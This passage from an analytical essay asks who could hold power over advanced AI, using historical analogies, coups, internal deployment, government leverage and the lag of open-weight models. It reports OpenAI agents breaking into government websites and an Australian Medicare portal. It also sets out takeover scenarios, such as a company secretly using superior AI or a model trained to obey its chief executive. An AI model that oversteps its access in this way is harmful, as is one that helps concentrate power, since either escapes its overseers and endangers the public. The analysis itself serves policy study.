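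American officials tried to replace their nuclear monopoly with a more durable system. In 1946 a committee associated with Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal concluded unanimously that a system relying on inspection offered no prospect of security. It proposed instead that an international body control all uranium and thorium, including the mines. That June the financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations, adding punishments that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would give up its bombs after the controls were in place. The Soviet government wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to surrender its veto, so the plan failed. Each side's preferred order would have left the other exposed in the meantime. The same dispute could easily arise over whose data centres come under international control first.

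Emery-Xu and colleagues think the United States might have turned its brief nuclear monopoly into lasting dominance, and they see no reason to expect similar restraint from whoever first builds transformative AI. But restraint was probably only part of the reason this didn't happen, as it is doubtful that the American lead was ever decisive. As late as 1947, the United States had at most a few dozen bombs, which aircraft had to deliver, and the Soviet army stood in the middle of Europe.

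AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that could make a monopoly either shorter or longer. It should be shorter because a thief who copies a model's weights has the finished product, whereas the Soviet government still had to build reactors after its spies brought home the designs. But AI helps with AI research, while a bomb does not help its owner design the next bomb, so a leader in AI might pull further ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that advanced AI may tend towards market concentration, which nuclear technology did not. Someone who cites 1949 as proof that every lead is temporary has to explain why the ease of theft will outweigh the leader's research advantage.

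### Encryption escaped, and the bomb mostly did not

Open spread has a close precedent in encryption software. In the early 1990s American law treated strong encryption as a munition, and companies could generally sell only weakened versions abroad, with 40-bit keys. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so an attacker has about a trillion 40-bit keys to try. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days, using about 120 workstations. American customers could have 128-bit keys, which have 2⁸⁸ times as many possible values, so the same machines would have needed nearly 10²⁵ years to try them all.

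US export controls on encryption failed largely because software is so easy to copy. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and people abroad soon had it. Customs officials investigated Zimmermann for three years, and prosecutors dropped the case in 1996. The export rules exempted printed books, so in 1997 PGP's makers shipped the source code of a newer version to Europe on paper, and volunteers there scanned it back into working software. A federal judge had ruled in 1996 that source code is a form of speech, and Emery-Xu and colleagues expect similar free-speech objections to any regulation of AI software. Meanwhile, foreign firms were selling strong encryption, and American firms complained that they were losing business. In January 2000 the government let companies export most encryption products after a single review.

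The export controls on encryption had some effect, since many foreign users of American software had weak keys for most of a decade. The episode still shows that a determined government can fail to contain a piece of software. But encryption mainly protects the people who use it, so we can learn little from the episode about a world in which the software is dangerous.

Nuclear weapons spread far more slowly than informed people feared. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 states might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them today. The spread was slow partly because making bomb material takes large industrial plants and only specialists handle the inputs. Politics mattered at least as much. Scholars cited by Emery-Xu and colleagues say the United States gave non-proliferation the same priority as rebuilding Europe. The great powers protected states that went without the bomb and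 threatened states that sought it. Even then, South Africa built nuclear weapons undetected. Efforts to prevent proliferation also weaken when the danger seems to recede. After the Cold War, the weaker Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom, the strict Western committee on exports to the Soviet bloc.

The nuclear powers restrained other states much more than they restrained themselves. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear example of major powers agreeing to restrict the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The superpowers capped their deployed warheads only after each could retaliate after any attack and an extra warhead had become nearly worthless. If every improvement in AI keeps bringing an advantage, the urge to race will not fade as it did with warheads.

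AI resembles both precedents, at different stages. Training a leading model takes huge numbers of scarce chips in large buildings, which is somewhat like enriching uranium. Once the weights are public, people can copy them as easily as they copied PGP. Running the model falls between the two. PGP worked on a home computer, but a large model may need hardware that few people own, which is one reason governments now control chips. The encryption case therefore supports the modest version of Open spread much better than the strong version, in which the public always has models as good as the best.

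### Why dictators need supporters

Selectorate theory models Weber's observation that rulers need a staff. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002), in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, define the selectorate, of size S, as the people with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, of size W, is the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay in power.

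*Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) uses examples from medieval England to Iraq. When Richard I died in 1199, the selectorate that chose the next king consisted of 197 barons and the pope. Saddam Hussein's Iraq had a large selectorate because every adult could vote, but his winning coalition was only the Republican Guard and his clan. In the Congo, King Leopold II relied on a small force of armed henchmen to extract the country's wealth. He was a constitutional monarch in Belgium at the same time, so his character alone can't explain how he ruled.

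The size of the coalition affects what a leader buys with public money. In the 2002 paper's example, a leader has $1,000, which could pay for a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. If the leader needs ten supporters, each could get $100 in cash instead and would prefer it. If the leader needs a hundred, each would get only $10 in cash and would prefer the public good. The two options are worth the same at fifty supporters, when each would get $20 in cash. Above fifty, even a selfish leader has a reason to provide the public good, which benefits everyone.

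Loyalty depends on the ratio W/S. Supporters who help a challenger win power can't be sure of a place in the new coalition, and in the model their chance of one is W/S. A simplified version with two years shows what this is worth to the incumbent. Suppose the leader has $1,000 a year, needs ten supporters and pays each of them *g* dollars a year. A challenger offers the whole budget in the first year, or $100 each, and then pays *g* in the second year to whoever is still in the coalition. A supporter gains nothing by defecting if

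2*g* ≥ 100 + (W/S)*g*, which means *g* ≥ 100/(2 − W/S).

With a selectorate of 20, W/S is one half, so the leader must pay each supporter about $67 and can keep about $333 a year. With a selectorate of 1,000, W/S is one hundredth, so the leader only has to pay each supporter about $50 and can keep almost $500. Leaders therefore do best with few essential supporters and many possible replacements. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think this is why a leader who cares only about staying in office would choose rigged elections with universal suffrage.

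Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, argue that the statistical method behind the theory's best-known results biases them by omitting relevant variables. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* questions whether the theory's two central concepts are much use in autocracies where formal rules of succession are missing or don't matter. These criticisms weaken the claim that coalition size explains most of what people credit to democracy, but they do less damage to the narrower claim that a ruler has to keep certain people content. If AI did those people's work, W could fall towards zero, and at zero the loyalty condition is meaningless because nobody is left to defect.

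### How rulers fall

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 autocrats who lost power after the Second World War, excluding those who died naturally or left under the regime's own rules. Coups by insiders removed 205 of them, or about 68 per cent. Popular uprisings removed 32, public pressure to democratise 30, assassins 20 and foreign intervention 16. Coups had a smaller role in the breakdown of whole autocratic regimes, setting off about half of those cases. Even so, an AI system that protected a ruler only from crowds would leave the larger danger of a coup by insiders.

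Coup plotters need cooperation too. *Seizing Power* (Singh, 2014) gives the most detailed account of how they get it, using data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. It treats coups as coordination games, whereas earlier writers had compared them to battles, which the stronger side wins, or to elections, which the more popular side wins. No officer wants to end up on the losing side, and each guesses which side will win by guessing what the others will do. There are two stable outcomes. Either everyone obeys the government because they expect everyone else to, or everyone obeys the plotters for the same reason.

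Suppose, using invented numbers, that an officer assigns a harm of 1 to violating their conscience by helping the plotters, and a harm of 10 to being on the losing side. If the officer thinks the coup will succeed with probability *p*, the expected harm is 1 + 10(1 − *p*) from joining and 10*p* from staying loyal. Joining has the lower expected harm once *p* passes 0.55, so an officer who dislikes the plotters will still join them if the coup seems slightly more likely than not to succeed.

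That explains why plotters rush to the radio station and announce that they have already won. Tom Davidson, who studies AI-enabled coups at the research organisation Forethought, explained in episode 46 of the AXRP podcast how a tenth of an army can carry out a coup if the rest of the soldiers can't find out what their colleagues think. Some plotters call the senior commanders to a meeting and declare that everyone present supports the coup, and nobody objects.

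Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, finds the theory useful but disputes Singh's view that ideology and civilians hardly matter. Seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana. In Tokyo in 1936, rebel officers held much of the city centre and some undecided commanders were leaning towards supporting them, until the emperor ordered the army to crush the revolt. In Turkey in 2016, plotters seized a television station, but President Erdoğan addressed the country through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. Both cases can fit the coordination game, because an emperor's order or a president's live broadcast changes what every officer expects the others to do. But they also show that shared beliefs can settle those expectations in advance. Davidson makes a similar point about the United States, where soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect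 their colleagues to be too.

An army of machines that all took orders from one person would have no such game to play.

### A few hundred Spaniards

The conquests of Mexico and Peru seem to show that a tiny group can take power without broad support. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) made the best-known version of this argument some years before *AI 2027*. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and took the emperor hostage at their first meeting. Kokotajlo infers that a small force with only somewhat better technology and cunning than its enemies can sometimes conquer a large part of the world.

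The first objection is that disease had weakened the defenders. Smallpox swept through Mexico before the final siege, and the Inca empire was suffering from a plague and a civil war when Pizarro arrived. After Matthew Barnett and others pressed this point, Kokotajlo added a caveat limiting the lesson to times of chaos, then withdrew the caveat after reading three long histories. Kokotajlo's third case gives some support for withdrawing it, because the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean without help from any plague, though holding ports is much easier than ruling an empire.

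The second objection, about allies, is more damaging. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés attacked the capital with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, so the Spaniards made up only about 0.5 to 1.2 per cent of the army. The rest, including the Tlaxcalans, had their own grievances against the Aztecs. The conquest could equally be described as a rebellion in which a small foreign contingent took control and later betrayed its partners. Kokotajlo accepts that diplomacy contributed much to Cortés's success, and suggests that a takeover might pit people with AI advisers against people without them. That is plausible, but the people with AI advisers would still need others to follow them.

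Kokotajlo also denies that he picked only the successes, arguing that conquistadors seldom failed. But some failed badly. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in 1520, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four survived. Afonso attacked Aden in 1513 but failed to capture it.

The victors did not rule for long either. Rivals killed Pizarro in 1541. The Spanish crown sent a viceroy to govern Mexico in 1535, and Cortés died in Spain without power. As with the East India Company, the state took over territory conquered by adventurers it had licensed or tolerated.

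### Testing an analogy

A reader who meets a historical comparison in an argument about AI can check it in five steps:

1. Write down which scenario it is meant to support, and what actually happened, with dates.
2. Identify what kept the arrangement going, particularly whose cooperation it needed.
3. Identify what ended it.
4. Ask whether AI would strengthen or weaken each of those conditions.
5. Look for cases that began in the same way and ended differently.

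Terzi and Marcuzzi, writing for interest.co.nz, argue that SpaceX resembles the East India Company more than Apple or Nvidia because it operates beyond the reach of any sovereign. But the Company kept its independence partly by collecting taxes and keeping an army on another continent, months from London by sea. SpaceX does neither, as Terzi and Marcuzzi partly concede when they say it is not about to tax anyone, and it launches most of its rockets from American soil under American licences. An essay in the Indian newspaper DT Next compares Nvidia's market value of over $5 trillion with Germany's annual output. But market value is the price of all a company's expected future profits, while annual output is what a country produces in one year, and comparing them doesn't show who would obey Nvidia in a dispute.

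The most important finding is that past rulers and companies depended on many people who could refuse to cooperate. The Company relied on Indian soldiers, the dictators in Svolik's data on their own officers, and Cortés on the Tlaxcalans. Their power could collapse when enough of these people stopped cooperating. The dependence did not make any of them kind, since for a century most of the Company's soldiers served it without rebelling. AI may remove this dependence if it can do the work of soldiers and officials. For now, AI still depends on chip makers, engineers and power-station crews, so a would-be ruler who replaced an army with machines would need to keep those people working or replace them too.

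## Can the developers keep control?

The East India Company lost its independence to a government that could lend it money and whose authority its own officers accepted. Unlike that company, AI companies have no soldiers, so they would lose sooner in a contest of force alone. If they do better, it will be because of their product, since an AI that can do AI research might strengthen its owner faster than anyone outside could respond.

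### What sponsors decide now

OpenAI controls the weights, access terms and rules of its best models, as Anthropic does for Claude. Wheatley notes that OpenAI has released a couple of open-weight models and Anthropic has released none. Developers also decide how long their own staff use a new model before customers get it. Training rules into a model gives developers more control than writing the same rules into a contract, because a customer can breach a contract and argue about it afterwards but can't use a model for a task it refuses to do.

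Courts, lawmakers, cloud companies and big customers have some power over most of these decisions, but outside checks are weakest on internal use. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking AI companies to give the government early access to their models, but the companies may decline. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the final version cut the voluntary review period from 90 days to 30. According to Newsday, Trump had cancelled an earlier signing because he disliked the text, and told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of the American lead over China. In any case, a review before release would miss a model that the company never released.

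### From a few months to a few years

In June 2026 Cotra described how a company could outgrow its rivals and then its government. The leading companies are a few months apart, which is a small gap at the present rate of progress. In an intelligence explosion, companies would make far more progress in the same few months, so the one in front could have systems vastly more capable than anyone else's.

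A rough calculation shows the size of the effect. The research group Epoch AI merges many standard tests of AI into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimated in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. So

lead in points = 14 × (pace of progress relative to today's) × (lead in years).

A three-month lead amounts to about 3.5 points at today's pace. At ten times that pace, it amounts to 35 points, or two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

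| Lead on the calendar | Points at today's pace | Points at three times the pace | Points at ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.2 | 3.5 | 11.7 |
| Three months | 3.5 | 10.5 | 35 |
| Six months | 7 | 21 | 70 |

The leader gets the same advantage if it speeds up before anyone else. Suppose a follower is 3.5 points behind when the leader's research starts to run ten times faster. Three months later, the follower reaches the level the leader had reached when it sped up, but by then the leader has gained another 35 points.

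Much depends on the tenfold figure, which is only an illustration. AI researchers need chips for their experiments, and a million of them sharing one company's data centres would spend a lot of time waiting. If progress were three times as fast as today, a three-month lead would be worth 10.5 points, or nine months of progress at the current pace. That would win many customers but probably wouldn't be enough to defeat an army. Competitors can also shorten the leader's head start by hiring its staff, stealing its model weights or studying its products, and open-weight models may catch up. No one knows how test scores translate into military strength. Cotra says the dynamics depend heavily on how fast the acceleration is, and claims only "a good chance" that a small lead would become a vast one.

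### Keeping the best models in-house

A company could make its lead larger, and harder to see, by not selling its best system. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it, and gives two reasons to expect more of it. First, AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers. If AI could take a company from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, the company might gain far more by using the AI itself than by selling access. Second, competitors can use a model sold on the open market in their own research.

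They acknowledge that their evidence that companies already do this is thin, because companies publish little about it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. It finished Voice Engine, a speech system, in late 2022 and made it public in early 2024. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out, the company had an equally capable model. A newer company, Safe Superintelligence, says its one product will be a safe superintelligence, which implies that it will sell nothing before then.

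None of these companies is known to have held a model back to gain power, and OpenAI seems to have delayed Voice Engine out of caution. But the examples suggest that a six-month delay is ordinary. At today's pace, that delay puts a company's private systems about 7 points ahead of its public ones, and at ten times the pace the gap would be 70 points.

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to measure a company's lead. They judge that the leading companies are months apart by comparing models they can test, and they can't test what a company keeps to itself. The private version may also have fewer restrictions. Stix and colleagues describe "helpful-only" models, which companies use in research but don't release. These models comply with every request from whoever directs them inside the company, including harmful requests, and no outside body supervises what the models may do with the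 company's code or data centres. Cotra thinks it plausible that a company with exclusive access to a vast superintelligent workforce could rapidly develop weapons that threatened the US military.

A company that stops selling its best model loses revenue but still has to pay for chips and electricity, so it needs patient investors, older products that keep earning, or an AI whose internal work makes money. As long as customers provide most of the money, sponsors have a strong reason to keep releasing their best models.

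### Why a government might still win

A government can stop an AI company without having better AI. Data centres are large, fixed in place and easy to find, and the biggest draw as much electricity as a city. Executives are subject to the government's laws. Police can enter the buildings, a court can freeze the bank accounts, and the grid operator can cut the power. Linch, a reader of Cotra's essay, thought partial or full nationalisation much more likely than a company overpowering the state. In Linch's scenario, the executive branch would have a great deal of control over the values given to the leading models and over when companies may release them. That would end Developer control, though it could give a president a similar amount of power.

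Automating its research would make an AI company more powerful, but also easier for a government to seize and keep running. Officials who seized a company in 2026 would still need its researchers, who could resign. Once AI did the research, the officials could manage with the model weights, the data centres and a few people who knew the passwords.

Cotra replies that the state may by then depend on the company. Soldiers, police, auditors and software security engineers will increasingly need AI to defend against other people's AI. If only one company's system is good enough, a government that switches it off exposes the country to any enemy with a system nearly as good. The danger is greater if the company has trained the system to obey its chief executive, because the officers who would have to raid the data centre would be relying on an AI that obeys their opponent.

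Both arguments can be right at different times. A government can use force if it notices the danger while it still has other suppliers, but it may not dare to if it notices later. A company can delay that discovery by hiding its progress, or make the government dependent sooner by selling eagerly to the army. It would be hard to do both with the same model, but a company could sell the army its second-best model and keep the best.

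### The Pentagon and Claude

A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War shows how a government can put pressure on a developer. Anthropic's contract terms barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. The department wanted looser terms, and when Anthropic refused, it labelled the company a supply chain risk. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the government also ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and told military contractors not to do even unrelated business with it.

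Anthropic sued in two courts, which ruled differently. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in Northern California, found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that its designation as a supply chain risk was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Lin permanently blocked the measures but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude. The federal appeals court in Washington heard the second case, which Fortune's *Judge* (2026) describes as separate and narrower, and upheld the label on 25 September by two votes to one.

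Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority's reasons directly concerned control of the model. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also argued over whether the contract ruled out using Claude in a military operation then under way overseas. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude's presence in its systems as a security risk, and that weighing such risks was a matter for the president and the secretary of war. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

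Even so, the government did not get Anthropic to change Claude's rules. It stopped buying Claude and barred its contractors from using it, so Anthropic lost a customer but kept the final say over its model. In Weber's sense of power, that is a modest success for the sponsor against the strongest state in the world. It is also a warning to other sponsors about the consequences of refusing, and some may quietly write looser rules to avoid the same treatment.

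The government could risk the quarrel with Anthropic because it had other suppliers. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) records agreements in May with eight AI companies to put their systems on the department's classified networks. Cotra's scenario begins when there is no second supplier. A refusal like Anthropic's would then amount to a veto over part of the country's defence, and a government would have to accept it or seize the company. We can therefore learn little from the dispute about the case that worries Cotra, except that officials were already willing to punish a company over two clauses in a contract.

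### Would the government notice in time?

The case for the state assumes that officials can tell when a company is becoming dangerous. Events in the second half of 2026 give reasons to doubt that they can.

The "morally binding" White House commitment of September 2026 gave officials no regular means of looking inside the companies. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough power to prevent unintended hacking, and bring in independent auditors. Trump explained part of the difficulty to reporters: "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models." He expected the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to deal with bad actors, which means acting after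 something has gone wrong.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the commitment a start. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the risks. The document barely changed the sponsors' control and added a president's endorsement, which is a weaker protection than a law. The president praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" a few months after the same administration had blacklisted one of them.

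Officials have also been slow to learn about mishaps. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found that OpenAI's agents had got into US government websites. Görgen reports that another OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, in June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox. If a government takes three months to hear of a break-in at its own health service, it could easily miss a research breakthrough inside a private company. Weapons would be harder to hide, because building them would require factories, materials and suppliers as well as software.

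The European Union has gone further than the United States. Under its AI Act, passed in 2024, the European Commission gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion, which is a substantial penalty, but one it could choose to pay if it expected a decisive lead.

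The power to close the market is more serious, since Europe has hundreds of millions of customers, but it works only on a company that wants to sell there. The Act's preamble also says that its obligations for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, provided that these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company that followed Cotra's second path, and kept its best system for itself, might argue that this exemption covers much of its research. However, Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the EU, and concluded that in most of them the word "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release, which would give regulators more room to act. Courts do not have to accept that reading, and the Commission has no police in California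 to enforce its decisions.

### OpenAI and the fear of one owner

Some sponsors set out to prevent this concentration of control. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a non-profit to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. They worried in particular that Google, which had bought the AI company DeepMind, would be alone in developing advanced AI. OpenAI's 2018 charter committed it to avoiding uses of advanced AI that "unduly concentrate power".

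Emails that emerged in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show how quickly the founders came to fear one another. When they discussed creating a for-profit company in 2017, Musk wanted control of it. That September Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, wrote to Musk and Altman that the proposed structure could leave Musk with "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence, the human-level AI they hoped to build. Sutskever reminded them that OpenAI's purpose was to avoid such a dictatorship. He also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. Musk left the board in 2018, and OpenAI created a for-profit arm the next year.

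In May 2026 a jury rejected Musk's $150 billion lawsuit over OpenAI's departure from its origins (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The jury did not have to decide whether OpenAI's structure would stop one person from taking control, so the verdict leaves that question open. The emails are more useful here, because they show that people who agreed about the danger, and had written that agreement into the organisation's purpose, still could not agree on anyone they trusted to run it.

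Altman returned to the theme in an August 2026 interview with the podcaster David Senra. He suggested that the fear of losing control of AI could itself put AI into too few hands, because frightened people will give up a lot of liberty for safety. Wheatley took this as a thinly veiled reference to Dario Amodei, who wants more government regulation. Altman has a point, since only the largest companies may be able to afford to meet costly safety rules. But OpenAI is one of those companies, it keeps its best models closed, and lighter regulation would leave more decisions to it. His warning is better evidence that the problem is widely recognised than that OpenAI intends to give up any control.

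### What trusts and share listings change

Company structure determines which of the sponsors makes the final decision. The best-known test came in November 2023, when the board of OpenAI's non-profit, which legally controlled the company, dismissed Altman. Almost all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. The board had the legal right to dismiss him but lacked the cooperation it needed to enforce its decision. Many employees also expected to sell shares soon at a high price, which gave them a financial reason to want the company intact. If an AI could have done their work, their threat to leave would have been far less effective and the board would have had more power in practice.

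OpenAI's business is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Since a reorganisation in 2025, a non-profit foundation has appointed its board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and it added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Under the arrangement Anthropic published in 2023, the trust would gain the right to choose a majority of the directors. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could still change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

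The trust is a check on investors who might want Anthropic to cut corners for profit. It does much less to address worries about Developer control itself, because the trustees are unelected private individuals. If they overrule the shareholders, the final say moves from one group inside the company's structure to another. In a crisis, as at OpenAI, their authority would depend on whether executives and engineers obeyed the directors the trustees had appointed.

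Anthropic then raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public in November 2026, the largest initial public offering on record, according to *Fourteen to One* (Herbst, 2026). That much cash makes a sponsor less dependent on any one backer, but the listing also adds thousands of owners who can sue. A listed company must tell investors about facts that matter to its value, and about 80 of the 261 pages in Anthropic's prospectus covered risks, including existential risks to humanity. If the company stopped selling its best model, shareholders would see costs rising without matching revenue and ask why. Disclosure duties make it harder to hide that a model is being kept for internal use only, although a company can describe its research in very general terms.

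In a chart cited by Herbst, the financier Steven Rattner put the stakes of about 5,300 founders and employees at $433 billion at the end of the first day's trading, including $163 billion held by the co-founders. These figures measure ownership, which can differ greatly from voting power. Zuckerberg, for example, owns roughly an eighth of Meta but controls a majority of its votes through a special class of stock. Whether one founder could overrule everyone else therefore depends on voting rights. Wealth also affects what employees can do. Those with large stakes can afford to resign over a decision they think dangerous, but while their fortune is still in the company's shares, they have a lot to lose by exposing the decision.

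A stock market listing also lets the state intervene more quietly, by buying shares. Herbst reports that the US government already holds stakes in around forty companies, including Intel. Buying shares would be slower than sending in the police, and a minority stake would not by itself give officials the final say, but it would give them lawful influence over the company before any emergency.

### Signs to watch

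Nobody can see who has the "final say" until there is a conflict, so forecasters have to watch for smaller changes that would decide its outcome.

| What to watch | Sponsors are gaining control if | Sponsors are losing control if |
|---|---|---|
| Time between internal use and release | It lengthens, and outsiders can't test the model in the meantime | Officials or auditors can test a model before staff rely on it |
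| Distance between the leading companies | One company pulls away and stays ahead | Rivals or open-weight models keep catching up |
| The army's suppliers | One company provides something nobody else can | Several companies offer systems that the army can swap |
| Disputes over a model's rules | Governments accept the company's limits | Companies drop their limits under pressure, or a law sets them |
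| Audit reports | They go only to the company's board | They go to a public body that can impose penalties |
| Money | The company's own use of AI pays for its expansion | It keeps needing loans, share sales or state contracts |

In late 2026, two of these signs pointed towards sponsors, at least in the United States, because audit reports went to the companies' own boards and review before release was voluntary. The supplier sign pointed the other way, since the Department of War had done without Claude. Neither side had won the dispute over Claude's rules. The number of suppliers is probably the most useful of the six signs, because it is fairly easy to check from public contracts and should change before a crisis. It would help to ask each year how long the armed forces would need to replace their main AI supplier. If the answer grew from weeks to years, the government would find it much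 harder to use its legal powers over the company, even if it still had all of them.

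## What happens if advanced AI spreads to everyone?

Every rival that catches up with the leading company gives the government another supplier and weakens the sponsors' position. If enough rivals catch up and some of them publish their models, nobody has the final say, and Developer control gives way to Open spread. In the modest version of that scenario, which looks likely, the public gets models as good as the best of 2026 within a few years. It is much less clear that the public will ever have the best models of the day, or that having them would give it much power.

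### Five ways out

The simplest way for advanced AI to spread is for a company to publish a model's weights, which nobody can undo. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, explained why in its July 2026 paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A developer that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, repair its safeguards, ban a customer or withdraw the model. It permanently loses these controls when it publishes the weights, because users can remove the safeguards and run private copies that nobody monitors.

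A company can also learn from a rival's model without seeing its weights. In a technique called distillation, it asks the model a huge number of questions through the ordinary paid service, then trains its own model to give similar answers. The copy may be shallower than the original. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did far worse than the leading American models at offensive hacking tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason.

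Someone who steals a model gets the model itself. One of the people behind *AI 2027* told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that security staff at the leading companies assume Chinese spies have probably got in already and could take anything they really wanted. This account is second-hand, and the staff may have been exaggerating. Even if they are right, a state that steals a model has good reason to keep it to itself, so theft alone adds one more holder without giving the public access.

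Guarding a model's weights does not stop other developers from reaching the same ability by themselves. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen in two models from competing companies, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Chinese company Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). When one developer publicly shows that something works, everyone else learns that it is worth attempting, as happened with the atomic bomb.

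The fifth way advanced AI can spread is through falling costs. An ability that only a large company can afford this year may be affordable for a student in three years, even if nobody leaks or publishes anything new.

### How far behind are the open models?

The usual way to measure how far an open-weight model lags behind closed ones is to take its score on a set of tests, find the first day a closed model reached that score, and count the days since. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this on 3 December 2026. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177.

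The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. It then grew by a day every day, as it always does until someone publishes a better model. Quoting the lag on a release day therefore gives the lowest figure.

Other measurements give longer lags. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a gap of about 4.4 months, measured by the length of task a model can complete. For hacking, AISI estimated a gap of 4 to 7 months in July, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI, places GLM-5.3 at the long end of the 4-to-7-month range. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the Moonshot model did about as well on three new simulated networks as a closed model from June, and that the gap had "broadly held".

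Several people have predicted that the gap will close, but the estimate depends heavily on which tests are used. In June 2026 Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended a straight line through one index and found that it reached zero on 3 December 2026, the day of Raschka's measurement. Dborin did not believe the forecast, because the average lag across 18 separate tests had stayed flat at just under five months. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against judging every generation of models by a single set of tests, since each test reflects the period in which it was made.

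When progress is faster, a lag of a given number of months means a larger gap in ability, as does a lead between companies. Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a lag of 4.4 months means that closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5)). If closed models improved twice as fast and the lag stayed the same, the ratio would rise to about 3.

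All these figures cover only models that outsiders can use. If a company had used its best model internally for six months before selling it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, the best open-weight model would be about nine months behind the one the company's own staff were using. So far, the evidence therefore supports the modest version of Open spread and counts against the strong one.

### A break-in for $168

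AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the institute's hardest hacking test, a simulated company network with strong security and no planted way in. AISI spent five months building it with a security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, never got in.

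Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, September 2026). If that rate applied to the break-in, the cost after *t* years would be $168/13ᵗ, or about $13 after one year and $1 after two. The table also includes a slower rate, chosen only for comparison.

| Time after December 2026 | Cost if it falls 13-fold a year | Cost if it falls 4-fold a year |
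|---|---|---|
| Now | $168 | $168 |
| 4 months | $71 | $106 |
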